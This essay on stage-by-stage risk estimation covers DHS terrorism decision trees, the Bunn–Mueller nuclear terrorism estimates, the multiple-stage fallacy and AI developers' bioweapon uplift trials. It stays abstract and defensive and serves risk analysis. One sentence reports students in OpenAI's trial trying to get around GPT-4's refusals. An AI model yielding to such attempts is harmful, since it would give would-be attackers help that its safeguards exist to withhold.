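As an example of how to solve such a tree, suppose that a successful attack by either of the two paths from earlier kills 10,000 people. For the same money, the government can either guard path A, as before, or stockpile a medicine that would save 40% of the victims of either path.

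The calculation starts with the last move. After an attack, the government uses the medicine if it has any, so a successful attack kills 6,000 people with the stockpile and 10,000 without it. If the government has bought the stockpile, expected deaths are 0.010 × 6,000 = 60 on path A and 48 on path B, so the attacker takes A. If the government has guarded A instead, expected deaths are 10 on A and 80 on B, so the attacker takes B. The government anticipates these choices, compares 60 expected deaths with 80, and buys the medicine.

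| Defence | Expected deaths by path A | By path B | Fixed 50–50 weights | Attacker picks the worse path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Guard path A | 10 | 80 | 45 | 80 |
| Stockpile medicine | 60 | 48 | 54 | 60 |

Guarding path A is better under the fixed weights, by 45 to 54, and buying the medicine is better under the decision tree. The decision tree calculates the probability that the attacker takes path A, which is 1 if the government buys the medicine and 0 if it guards A.

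The example also shows how much the DHS objection matters. Suppose attackers often misjudge the options and pick the more damaging path with probability q. If q is 0.5, they are guessing, and the results match the 50–50 column. Guarding A leaves 10 + 70q expected deaths and the medicine leaves 48 + 12q, so the two are equal when q is about 0.66. The government should therefore buy the medicine if it thinks attackers would pick the more damaging path more than about two times in three, even if it doubts that their consequence models are as good as its own.

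The committee admitted that its optimization model was very conservative, since it prepares the defender for the worst attack, but thought that good management required this. It also argued that the defender does better than the model predicts if the terrorists aren't trying to cause the most damage. This is true for any given defence. With the medicine in place, attackers who guess cause 54 expected deaths instead of 60. But the government may still have bought the wrong defence, because guarding A would have cut expected deaths to 45.

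A tree that leaves out the frequency of attempts assumes that an attack is under way. It can represent terrorists changing paths, but it cannot represent them giving up unless "do not attack" is one of their options. Without that option, the model will underestimate the value of defences that work mainly by discouraging people from trying.

Both sides made concessions. The committee said that perhaps none of its models was adequate alone, and recommended using them in addition to event trees, not as a complete replacement. It noted that a third model in its appendices, which used game theory, could not yet choose among packages of defences, and that nobody knew how long it would take to run on realistic problems. It also suggested testing the assessment's scenarios with exercises in which people play the terrorists. DHS agreed that it needed to improve its modelling of intelligent adversaries,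 and said it had budgeted for several decision-analysis projects for fiscal year 2009. They still disagreed about whether officials could use the 2006 results in the meantime. DHS argued that a question that still divided risk analysts was no reason to discard a whole assessment.

### When attackers know more than the analysts

To support that argument, DHS had asked Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to poll other experts and review the literature. Some of the experts thought an analysis of terrorism risk would have serious shortcomings without probabilistic methods. In 2010, the two men and three co-authors defended those methods in a journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They considered intelligence analysts one of the best sources on terrorists' intentions, but a limited one that should be used alongside models of terrorist behaviour.

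Their central claim was that every probability is conditional on what the person estimating it knows, and that a judgment about terrorists is no different in this respect from one about a reactor or a flood. They recommended a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequence.

Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) criticizes both this claim and the formula. It names decision trees like those of Parnell and his co-authors as one way to do the analysis properly, and does not criticize theirs.

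Some of their examples involve attackers who can read the defender's analysis. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the attack they rank first has no chance of happening. In another example, an attacker with no idea what will work copies whatever the experts rank first, so a random list would predict the attacker's choice as well as an expert one. These two examples apply less well to the 2006 assessment because DHS classified it, though attackers might infer some of its conclusions from visible defences.

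Even without a leak, an attacker may wait for a day when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose the chance is 0.1 on nine days out of ten and 0.5 on the tenth. Someone who attacks on the first available day succeeds 14% of the time on average, while someone who waits for a good day succeeds 50% of the time but waits ten days on average. The formula uses separate expert estimates for the probability of attack and the probability of success, but in this example both depend on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

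Their main example is about learning. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan X has a 0.3 chance of success and plan Y has 0.6, and both sides know this. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many people die. A successful attack kills one million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can spend its whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the money, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. With these figures, the attacker will choose Y because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender should spend the whole budget defending against Y.

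But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether Y would work. In that case the attacker uses Y 60% of the time and X otherwise. Brown and Cox calculate that spending the whole budget on defending against Y would then save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the money would save 576,000. The same arithmetic gives the expected deaths for each defence and each kind of attacker.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker tests Y | Attacker tests both plans | Worst case |
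|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on X | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Everything on Y | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox argue that a defender who does not know what the attacker can learn has no single correct probability to assign to each plan. They recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. In this example, that defence is the split, which doubles the expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing but protects against an attacker who learns a great deal.

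Someone who prefers ordinary probabilities could assign one to the attacker testing Y. Considering only the first two columns, spending everything on Y is better if that probability is below 62.5%, and splitting is better if it is above. The example therefore shows that an analyst who goes straight from "Y is more likely to work" to "they will choose Y" has missed a step, but it does not prove that attackers' choices cannot have probabilities. Brown and Cox partly agree. They say that it is possible to model what an attacker may learn, and that concentrating on Y is right when the attacker cannot learn much.

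They make a mistake when they say that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can test both plans. Such an attacker makes fewer attempts, because 28% of the time neither plan would work and the attacker does nothing. But the attacker succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who learns nothing and always tries Y.

The attacker's assumed goal also matters. If the attacker wanted to kill as many people as possible and saw all the money go to Y, they would switch to X without doing any research, because expected deaths would be 300,000 with X and only 60,000 with Y. The backward calculation of Parnell and his co-authors would then also recommend splitting the money, which holds expected deaths to 120,000.

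Brown and Cox's last example shows how differences in attackers' capability can mislead a defender. In their invented records of 2,111 past attacks, type X succeeded 46% of the time and type Y 11%, which would naturally lead a defender to strengthen the defences against X. But elite and ordinary attackers each did about twice as well with Y. The elite succeeded in 50% of their X attacks and 10 of their 11 Y attacks, and ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. X had the higher overall rate because elite attackers carried out nearly all the X attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the Y attacks. If better defences against X pushed every attacker to Y and each group's success rate with Y held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

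In the earlier four-stage example, averaging over capable and incapable groups made the simple product too low. Here it leads the defender to choose the wrong target. The example does not explain why elite attackers who knew that Y worked better had used it in only 11 of 1,011 attacks. They may have preferred X because it did more damage. If so, the success rate alone would not show whether the switch to Y left the defender worse off.

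Ezell responded in a letter that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations he had already identified in his article, and that it was an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. In the elite-attacker example, an analyst who has only the combined records cannot work out what the attackers know, even by thinking carefully about their point of view.

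Ezell also objected that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work on a real assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but Ezell's objection is also valid, because a counterexample shows that an error is possible but does not measure its size in the DHS tree.

The evidence about experts is also less direct than either side suggested. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting for the claim that expert judgments of what other nations and leaders will do are slightly worse than random guesses. That is not a test of how well intelligence analysts judge which weapon a terrorist group would choose. Ezell pointed to a Pentagon crisis-warning system with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that simple models came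 close to those standards by relying on past values of the events they were predicting. According to the evaluation, such a model will miss every new outbreak of conflict. Terrorists who changed their plans in response to a new defence would similarly break with the past.

By the end of the exchange, Brown and Cox had written that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how analysts do it. A later approach, adversarial risk analysis, does not assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The defender imagines many plausible attackers with different aims and beliefs, and works out each one's best choice. If 70% of them would take path B, the defender gives B a probability of 0.7 in its own tree.

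This gives the committee what it asked for, because the choice probabilities come from an analysis and change with the defences. It also answers the DHS objection that terrorists cannot rank their options accurately, because the imagined attackers can hold mistaken beliefs. But the defender still has to guess how those beliefs vary, and DHS said in 2008 that the data for such guesses did not exist.

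### DHS assessments after 2008

Public records show that DHS paid for research on adversary models, but not that it adopted one. A notice reproduced by Inknowvation (2009), a database of small-business research awards, describes a DHS contract for a prototype tool to help officials choose medical countermeasures. According to the notice, existing tools for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism did not model intelligent adversaries. The prototype was meant to supplement probabilistic risk assessment with simpler decision analysis.

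In 2011, DHS produced an integrated terrorism assessment in three parts, covering biological attacks, chemical attacks, and radiological and nuclear attacks. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of a federal study that compared terrorist attacks with other national disasters, took its figures for these attacks from the integrated assessment. It says all three parts used probabilistic risk assessment "of substantial complexity and maturity". Its overview of the method does not mention adversary models. It refers readers to the article by Ezell and his co-authors for a fuller account, and calls the National Research Council's review somewhat dated but still the most comprehensive and critical one.

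That description does not show whether DHS changed how it handled terrorists' choices, because an analyst would still call an event tree a probabilistic risk assessment if its choice probabilities came from an adversary model. The technical reports that would show where the probabilities came from are separate documents, and DHS classified the estimates themselves.

The figures that DHS passed to the national comparison gave the frequency of successful attacks, which for biological weapons meant attacks that released an agent. They left out plots that failed or that the authorities stopped. Each frequency therefore combined the initiation rate with the probability of reaching a release. Even if the figures had been public, a reader could not have told from them whether DHS expected many attempts with poor odds or a few with good ones, or whether the rate or the probability would change if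 terrorists responded to a new defence.

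## Two opposite estimates of nuclear terrorism from the same method

DHS classified the probabilities in its 2006 tree, so outsiders cannot test how much the results change when they divide the attack into different stages. They can do this with two estimates of nuclear terrorism whose inputs are published. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) worked through an example in which the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack somewhere in the world is 29% over ten years. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) calculated that a single attempt would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, on assumptions he considered heavily biased in the terrorists' favour.

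Matthew Bunn was a nuclear security researcher at Harvard who had advised the White House. John Mueller is a political scientist who thinks people have feared nuclear weapons far too much since 1945. Each estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages of an attack.

### Bunn's three stages

Bunn assumed that two groups want a nuclear weapon and are capable enough to have some chance of getting one, and that each has a 0.3 chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That makes an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six a decade. Each attempt follows one of four routes to a weapon or to the material for one.

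| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Any route | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

A group that gets the material has a 0.4 chance of turning it into a working weapon, and then a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The probability that an attempt ends in an attack is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. (One line of the article misprints the state route's 0.05 as 0.5, but the answer is correct for 0.05.) With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability of an attack is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year probability is 29%. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected cost is $1.17 trillion a decade.

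These probabilities are conditional. The 0.4 applies only to groups that already have the material, and every figure applies only to groups with some real capability.

Bunn wrote that nobody could calculate the risk reliably, and that informed estimates for a major city over a decade ran from 1% to 50%. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of building a weapon would lower his ten-year figure to 8%. For the figure to be 1% with six attempts a decade, each attempt would need about a one in 600 chance of succeeding from start to finish. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation plausible but put the yearly probability about ten times lower, because the material is so hard to get.

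The historical record does little to show which estimate is right. Bunn counted three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the previous fifteen years, which would mean a yearly chance of 10% to 20% for each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With 10% to 20%, his ten-year result would be between 11% and 21%. None of the known attempts had led to an attack, but if each of six attempts had a 0.056 chance of success, there would be a 71% chance that all of them failed, so both men would have expected six failures.

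Bunn also used the model to compare policies. He assumed that better security at nuclear sites would halve the chance of success for both kinds of theft, cut the chance of success on the black market by 40% and make each group 20% less likely to try. The ten-year probability then falls from 29% to 14%. He reported a larger fall, to 9.4%, from a counterterrorism effort that eliminates a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. But that calculation starts from 0.034, the yearly probability of an attack, instead of 0.056, the probability that one attempt succeeds. The corrected result is about 15%, so the two policies reduce the risk by about the same amount.

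### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller examined the scenario that most analysts considered most likely, in which terrorists obtain material illicitly and build a crude weapon themselves. He listed 20 barriers they would have to overcome in getting the material, moving it, recruiting a skilled and loyal team, building the weapon in secret, and getting it to the target.

If the chance of passing each of the 20 barriers is one in two, the chance of passing them all is one in 2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, which Mueller thought somewhat more realistic, the chance of passing them all is one in 3²⁰, or one in 3,486,784,401. He called the exercise tentative and perhaps only illustrative.

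Repeated attempts make little difference at these odds. By Mueller's arithmetic, with a one in two chance of passing each barrier, a hundred attempts would give about a one in 10,000 chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give about one in 1,000. He thought a dozen attempts might be conceivable but hundreds were not. He also expected later attempts to be harder, because each failure would show defenders a weakness to fix, whereas Bunn gave every attempt the same odds.

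Mueller cited two calculations by other analysts that used fewer barriers. Michael Levi assumed ten barriers with an 80% chance of passing each, which gives an 11% chance of overall success. Brian Jenkins assumed three barriers with a 50% chance at each, which gives 12.5%. Mueller argued that even these odds might deter a group that was staking everything on success. Both estimates are more than 100,000 times higher than his own estimate of one in a million, although he and Jenkins used the same 50% chance at each barrier.

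### Where the difference comes from

Bunn's estimate of 0.056 for a single attempt is about 59,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Roughly sorting Mueller's barriers into Bunn's three stages shows where the difference arises.

| Bunn's stage | Bunn's probability | Mueller's barriers | Mueller's product at 0.5 each | Value per barrier that would match Bunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 0.20 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.72 |
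| Turning it into a weapon | 0.40 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Delivering and detonating it | 0.70 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.93 |
| Whole attempt | 0.056 | 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.87 |

Bunn's three stage probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.38, lower than Mueller's 0.5 per stage. If Bunn had used 0.5 at each stage, his end-to-end probability would have been 0.125, more than twice what he got. Mueller's overall estimate is still much lower than Bunn's because Mueller multiplied 20 probabilities instead of three.

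The number of groups and attempts explains little of the gap between Mueller's estimate and Bunn's. If each attempt has Mueller's success probability of about one in a million, six attempts a decade give a ten-year probability of one in 175,000. Reaching Bunn's 29% would take about 360,000 attempts a decade.

Bunn's four routes don't explain the gap either. Each attempt in his model uses only one route, so the 0.20 chance of getting the material is an average over the four. If every group chose theft with an insider's help, the end-to-end probability would rise to 0.084. Having four routes would matter much more if a group could try another after one failed. If the chances were independent, a group that could try all four would get the material 57% of the time.

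Mueller's list includes no second tries. Some failures, such as arrest, would end an attempt, but a group that fails to recruit one specialist can look for another. If ten of the 20 barriers allowed a second independent try, the chance of passing each of those ten would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of passing all 20 would rise 58-fold, to about one in 18,000.

The wording of the barriers has a similar effect. One requires that nothing significant go wrong during a long manufacturing process. Few projects meet that condition, so a low probability seems reasonable. An expert asked whether the group could fix whatever went wrong would probably give a higher one.

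Mueller tried to make the barriers independent, but conceded that they might not be so in the strict statistical sense. As an example, he noted that a group that chooses its members for loyalty is less likely to be betrayed but more likely to lack the necessary skill. But in many other cases, passing one barrier makes passing others more likely. About half of the barriers are different ways of staying unnoticed, and a group that has stayed unnoticed through the first ten or so is probably either careful or up against inattentive police. If ten such barriers are independent and the chance of passing each is one in two, the chance of passing all ten is about one in 1,000. If a single fact, such as whether the police were paying attention, decided all ten, they would count as one barrier, and the end-to-end probability would rise from about one in a million to one in 2,048. The true probability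 presumably lies between those two figures.

Mueller answered that such links could not change his conclusion, because a thousandfold correction would only raise one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. But the correction could be much larger. If one group in a hundred had a 90% chance of passing each barrier, and the others were weak enough that the average at every barrier was still one in three, the capable groups would succeed in 12% of their attempts. The chance of success over all groups would be about one in 820, more than four million times Mueller's figure.

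The disagreement is then about whether any such group exists. Bunn thought there were one or two. Mueller argued in a separate chapter that even al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons might have been exaggerated. A reply to the sceptics from Harvard's Belfer Center, where Bunn worked, lists the claim about terrorists' intent and capability separately from the claim that their odds are vanishingly small. The list of barriers is relevant only to the odds, which depend heavily on which group makes the attempt.

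### The same task in more stages

Mueller noted that he could just as easily have made his list longer by splitting one barrier into three. That barrier requires that the material not be a fraud, part of a police sting or of poor quality. With a probability of one in two for each new barrier, the split alone would cut the end-to-end probability to a quarter, from one in a million to one in 4.2 million, with no change in the terrorists or the defences.

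Suppose an attempt has five stages, each with a 0.5 probability of success, so it succeeds one time in 32. An analyst then divides each stage into four smaller ones. The task is no harder, so the 20 new probabilities must still multiply to one in 32, which makes them about 0.84 each if they are equal. A judge who is unsure about each of the 20 stages and assigns them all 0.5 will get an estimate about 33,000 times too low.

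| Number of stages | Average that gives the right answer | Answer if the judge says 0.5 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 in 32 | none |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 in 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 33,000 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 34 billion |

Most judges would raise their estimates somewhat as the steps got smaller. A judge who raised them only halfway to the correct value, to 0.67 at each of 20 stages, would still underestimate the overall probability by a factor of about 94. Merging stages, as the National Research Council advised DHS to do for other reasons, reduces this error because it leaves fewer estimates to adjust.

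A short list of stages can also produce a bad estimate. Bunn's 0.4 for turning the material into a weapon covers everything in ten of Mueller's barriers, and someone who puts one number on so large a task may overlook some of the ways it can fail.

### Experiments on parts and wholes

Psychologists have tested both of these worries, though not with attacks. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the main experiment. One group of college students saw the full diagram, with six named causes and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named causes missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each category on the page.

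Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and a combined 39% under the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students whose diagram lacked those three causes should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about twice 7.8% there and shifted most of the missing share to the causes they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged that cars fail to start less often overall. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students.

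People also judged a cause to be more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. However, *Fault Trees* reports only small effects from adding detail to the whole diagram or to some of its branches, which suggests that people adjust to some extent. Estimates in the main task also had to add up to 100, which limits how far extra detail can inflate them, but nothing similar limits the product of 20 stage probabilities.

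The causes in the car experiment were alternatives, so their probabilities add. If people give a cause more weight when it is split in two, the total tends to rise. The stages of an attack are all necessary, so their probabilities multiply, and the same habit lowers the result because people give each listed stage a sizable chance of failure. Forgetting a necessary stage makes an attack look too easy, while forgetting an alternative route makes it look too hard.

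Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, studied how people judge a whole sequence at once. Her subjects chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices showed that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probability of its individual events. As a result, they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen 48% of the time. A person whose estimate leans toward 90% would bet on all seven happening rather than on a coin toss, although the coin toss is slightly more likely to win.

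People seem to overestimate the probability of combined events even after practice with the individual events. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people with more experience of the individual events gave estimates that tracked the true combined probabilities better but were still too high.

These experiments used gambles and cars, and nobody can check a judgment about nuclear terrorism against the true answer. Still, they suggest that Bunn and Mueller were exposed to opposite errors. Bunn multiplied his three stages correctly, so the error in Bar-Hillel's experiment could affect him only within a stage, where he had to judge a long series of steps as a whole. That error would make his stage probabilities too high. Mueller risked giving moderate probabilities to small steps that should have had higher ones, which would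 make his answer too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, named the second error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 2% chance overall, which is an average of about 0.52 per stage, but Trump won the nomination.

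One result cannot show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. Yudkowsky criticized the reasoning behind the estimate. His most important criticism was that later stages need conditional probabilities, and that people find it hard to imagine the world in which the earlier stages have succeeded. As quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suspected that Silver had pictured Trump winning delegates without updating his original beliefs about Trump and the electorate. The same thing happens when someone judges Mueller's sixteenth barrier with an average terrorist group in mind, instead of one that has already passed fifteen.

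Yudkowsky also thought people were reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1. The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with the 2016 campaign, when prediction markets at one point gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of being nominated at the convention if he did. A 90% estimate sounds rash to someone who has read about overconfidence, but a person who refuses to go that high can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages. Finally, he objected that such lists often treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.

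Critics of the name "multiple-stage fallacy" reply that multiplying stages is not a fallacy, and that the errors Yudkowsky described lie in the numbers people put into the chain rule. They also worry that the label lets a reader dismiss any staged estimate without pointing to a wrong number. This seems right. The number of barriers in Mueller's list proves nothing by itself, so a fair criticism would ask whether one in two is a sensible estimate at each barrier for a group that has passed all the earlier ones. Mueller would answer that one in two is far too generous for most of the barriers.

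The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. Someone who wants an event to seem likely can list many ways it could happen and give each a modest probability. Twenty independent routes with a 10% chance each give an 88% chance that at least one works, but if the true figure for each route is 1%, the chance is 18%. Because people find moderate numbers reasonable in both cases, a long list of necessary stages lowers the estimate and a long list of alternative routes raises it.

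One way to check an expert's estimates is to ask for both the probability of passing each barrier and the overall probability. Mueller's one in two at each of his last five barriers implies that a group with a finished weapon would fail to deliver and detonate it 97% of the time. Bunn thought it would fail 30% of the time, which is equivalent to a success probability of about 0.93 at each of the five barriers if all are equally hard. An expert who accepts Mueller's five numbers but finds 97% too high, or who accepts Bunn's 30% but finds 0.93 per barrier too high, has to revise one of the two answers.

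### What the difference means for spending

If there are six attempts a decade and an attack costs $4 trillion, as Bunn assumed, then Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt gives an expected cost of about $23 million a decade. His one-in-3.5-billion chance gives about $7,000. Bunn estimated $1.17 trillion a decade.

Despite this gap, both men favoured securing the world's stocks of nuclear material, Bunn as an urgent global campaign and Mueller as a sensible and fairly cheap precaution. Halving the probability of one stage halves either man's overall probability, so their disagreement affects the size of the budget much more than the choice of defences. A programme that cost $10 billion a decade and cut the risk by 5% would prevent expected losses of about $58 billion on Bunn's figures and about $1 million on the more generous of Mueller's.

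## Stage-by-stage tests by AI developers

Bunn and Mueller had to guess their probabilities because nobody can run a trial of terrorists, but AI developers can test people on something close to a single stage. Since 2024 developers have given people written tasks that match parts of an attack, let some of them use an AI system, and compared their scores with those of the others. The developers' lists of stages closely resemble the phases of the DHS tree, but they have rarely multiplied their results into an end-to-end probability.

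### A risk formula with and without AI

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, which Matthew Walsh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, first posted in January 2024 and revised that June, applies the risk formula of scenario, probability and consequence to AI. It compares each attack scenario with an otherwise identical one in which the attackers use AI. AI raises the risk if it increases either the probability or the consequence without reducing the other by more. The probability of an attack is the product of the probabilities of five stages: ideation, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery.

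Both twins have the same five stages because Walsh judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a stage or make a later one unnecessary. If they could, he would have to compare chains of different lengths, like Bunn's and Mueller's.

Walsh also warned that probability and consequence affect each other. A more dangerous strain raises the consequence, but it may be harder to acquire, which lowers the probability. It may also provoke a stronger public health response, which lowers the consequence. Walsh held the consequence fixed to allow a comparison, and he argued that analysts should do the same until someone shows that AI-assisted engineering leads to worse outcomes than ordinary engineering.

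### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, provided some of the data the framework needed. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half could use only the internet and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote one task for each of five stages, which OpenAI called ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants did all five tasks in random order, and most finished in about three hours.

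Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had been written with AI help. On accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points more than students without it. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between the groups came from expertise and how much from the model.

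Within each task, graders scored steps roughly as the chain rule would, giving a participant who missed a basic step no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. OpenAI did not link the tasks to each other in this way. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so that no participant would learn a complete route to a weapon. That was a sensible precaution, but as a result the five scores do not describe any one attack.

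None of the differences was statistically significant. With 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects, and OpenAI used a stricter significance threshold because it was making many comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant at the usual threshold if it had been the only comparison. Gains too small to detect at any one of five stages can still multiply into a large change in the product of the stage probabilities.

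OpenAI then tried to define how large a gain would be worrying. In principle only a score of 10 meant that a participant had completed the task correctly, but hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on ideation, so the company set its level of concern at 8. On almost every task, more participants reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that turning such results into a calibrated threshold for risk "turns out to be difficult". It could not say how much easier access to information would have to become to be dangerous, and it expected the answer to change as laboratory services made information easier to act on. It also distrusted the usual significance tests, which guard mainly against false alarms even though a missed danger may do far more harm in a warning system.

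OpenAI was also cautious because the internet-only groups had found dangerous material more easily than it expected. Since bioterrorism had remained rare, the company thought the bottleneck was probably elsewhere, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in using one. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which later joined OpenAI for further tests, noted that the earlier experiments had focused on written tasks.

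### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI did not multiply its results across stages, but Walsh's June 2024 revision did. He treated the accuracy scores as probabilities, drew one for each of the five stages from OpenAI's results, multiplied them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average product was 0.005 without GPT-4 and 0.017 with it. Using an invented toll of 100,000 deaths for a successful attack, he calculated 500 expected deaths without GPT-4 and 1,700 with it.

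The product with AI help, 0.017, is 3.4 times the product without it, 0.005, which is surprising for a study that found no significant effect. Over five stages, these products correspond to typical scores of 4.4 and 3.5 out of 10. AI help therefore raises the typical stage score by about one point, or a factor of 1.28, and 1.28 to the fifth power is 3.4.

The ratio depends on the assumption that a score of 4 out of 10 means a 40% chance of success, which OpenAI's own rubric contradicts. If only a 10 counts as passing, almost nobody passed most of the stages, with or without GPT-4, and both products would be close to zero. Walsh also described his product as the probability of developing a plan, and he acknowledged that making a plan is different from carrying it out. Multiplying that probability by 100,000 deaths treats every sound plan as a completed attack. If one plan in 1,000 led to an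 attack, the expected deaths would be 0.5 and 1.7. The ratio would still be 3.4 if AI made no difference to the execution.

Walsh also drew each stage's probability independently, as DHS had done. Someone who did well on one task probably did well on others, so his average products are probably too low. He presented the numbers as an exercise with notional values, and wrote that the many assumptions might limit the method's use for quantitative assessments.

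He suggested instead rating each stage low, medium or high. He judged that an unskilled attacker has a high chance of passing ideation but a low chance at acquisition, production and weaponization. AI help at those three stages would therefore matter more than help with ideation, where there is little room to improve.

### Anthropic's cut-offs

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked people to plan the whole acquisition of a biological weapon and graded each plan as one piece of work, rather than scoring stages separately. It reported the results that May in the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

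In Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the models without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

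Anthropic compared these ratios with two cut-offs to decide whether a model needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it requires once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Sonnet 4 was below 2.8 and did not need the protections. Opus 4 was also below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to the cut-off to rule out the danger, and released it with the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

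Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, pointed out that the origin of the cut-offs is unclear. Five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which is impossible unless the scale runs past 100%. If "raw uplift" means the gain in the score, the other figure has the same problem, since 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Both would fit a control group that scored 20%, because a perfect score would be exactly five times that and 80 points above it. In Anthropic's trial, only the 2.8 cut-off was within reach, at a score of 70%.

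The ratio is also imprecise. Anthropic reported both the control score and the Opus 4 score with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both cut-offs.

Anthropic wrote that written trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still used a similar cut-off, to be conservative. That choice is conservative if AI helps mainly with planning, but if a model also helped at a later stage, the two ratios would multiply. If Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 also applied at one later stage, the combined ratio would be 2.89, which is above the cut-off.

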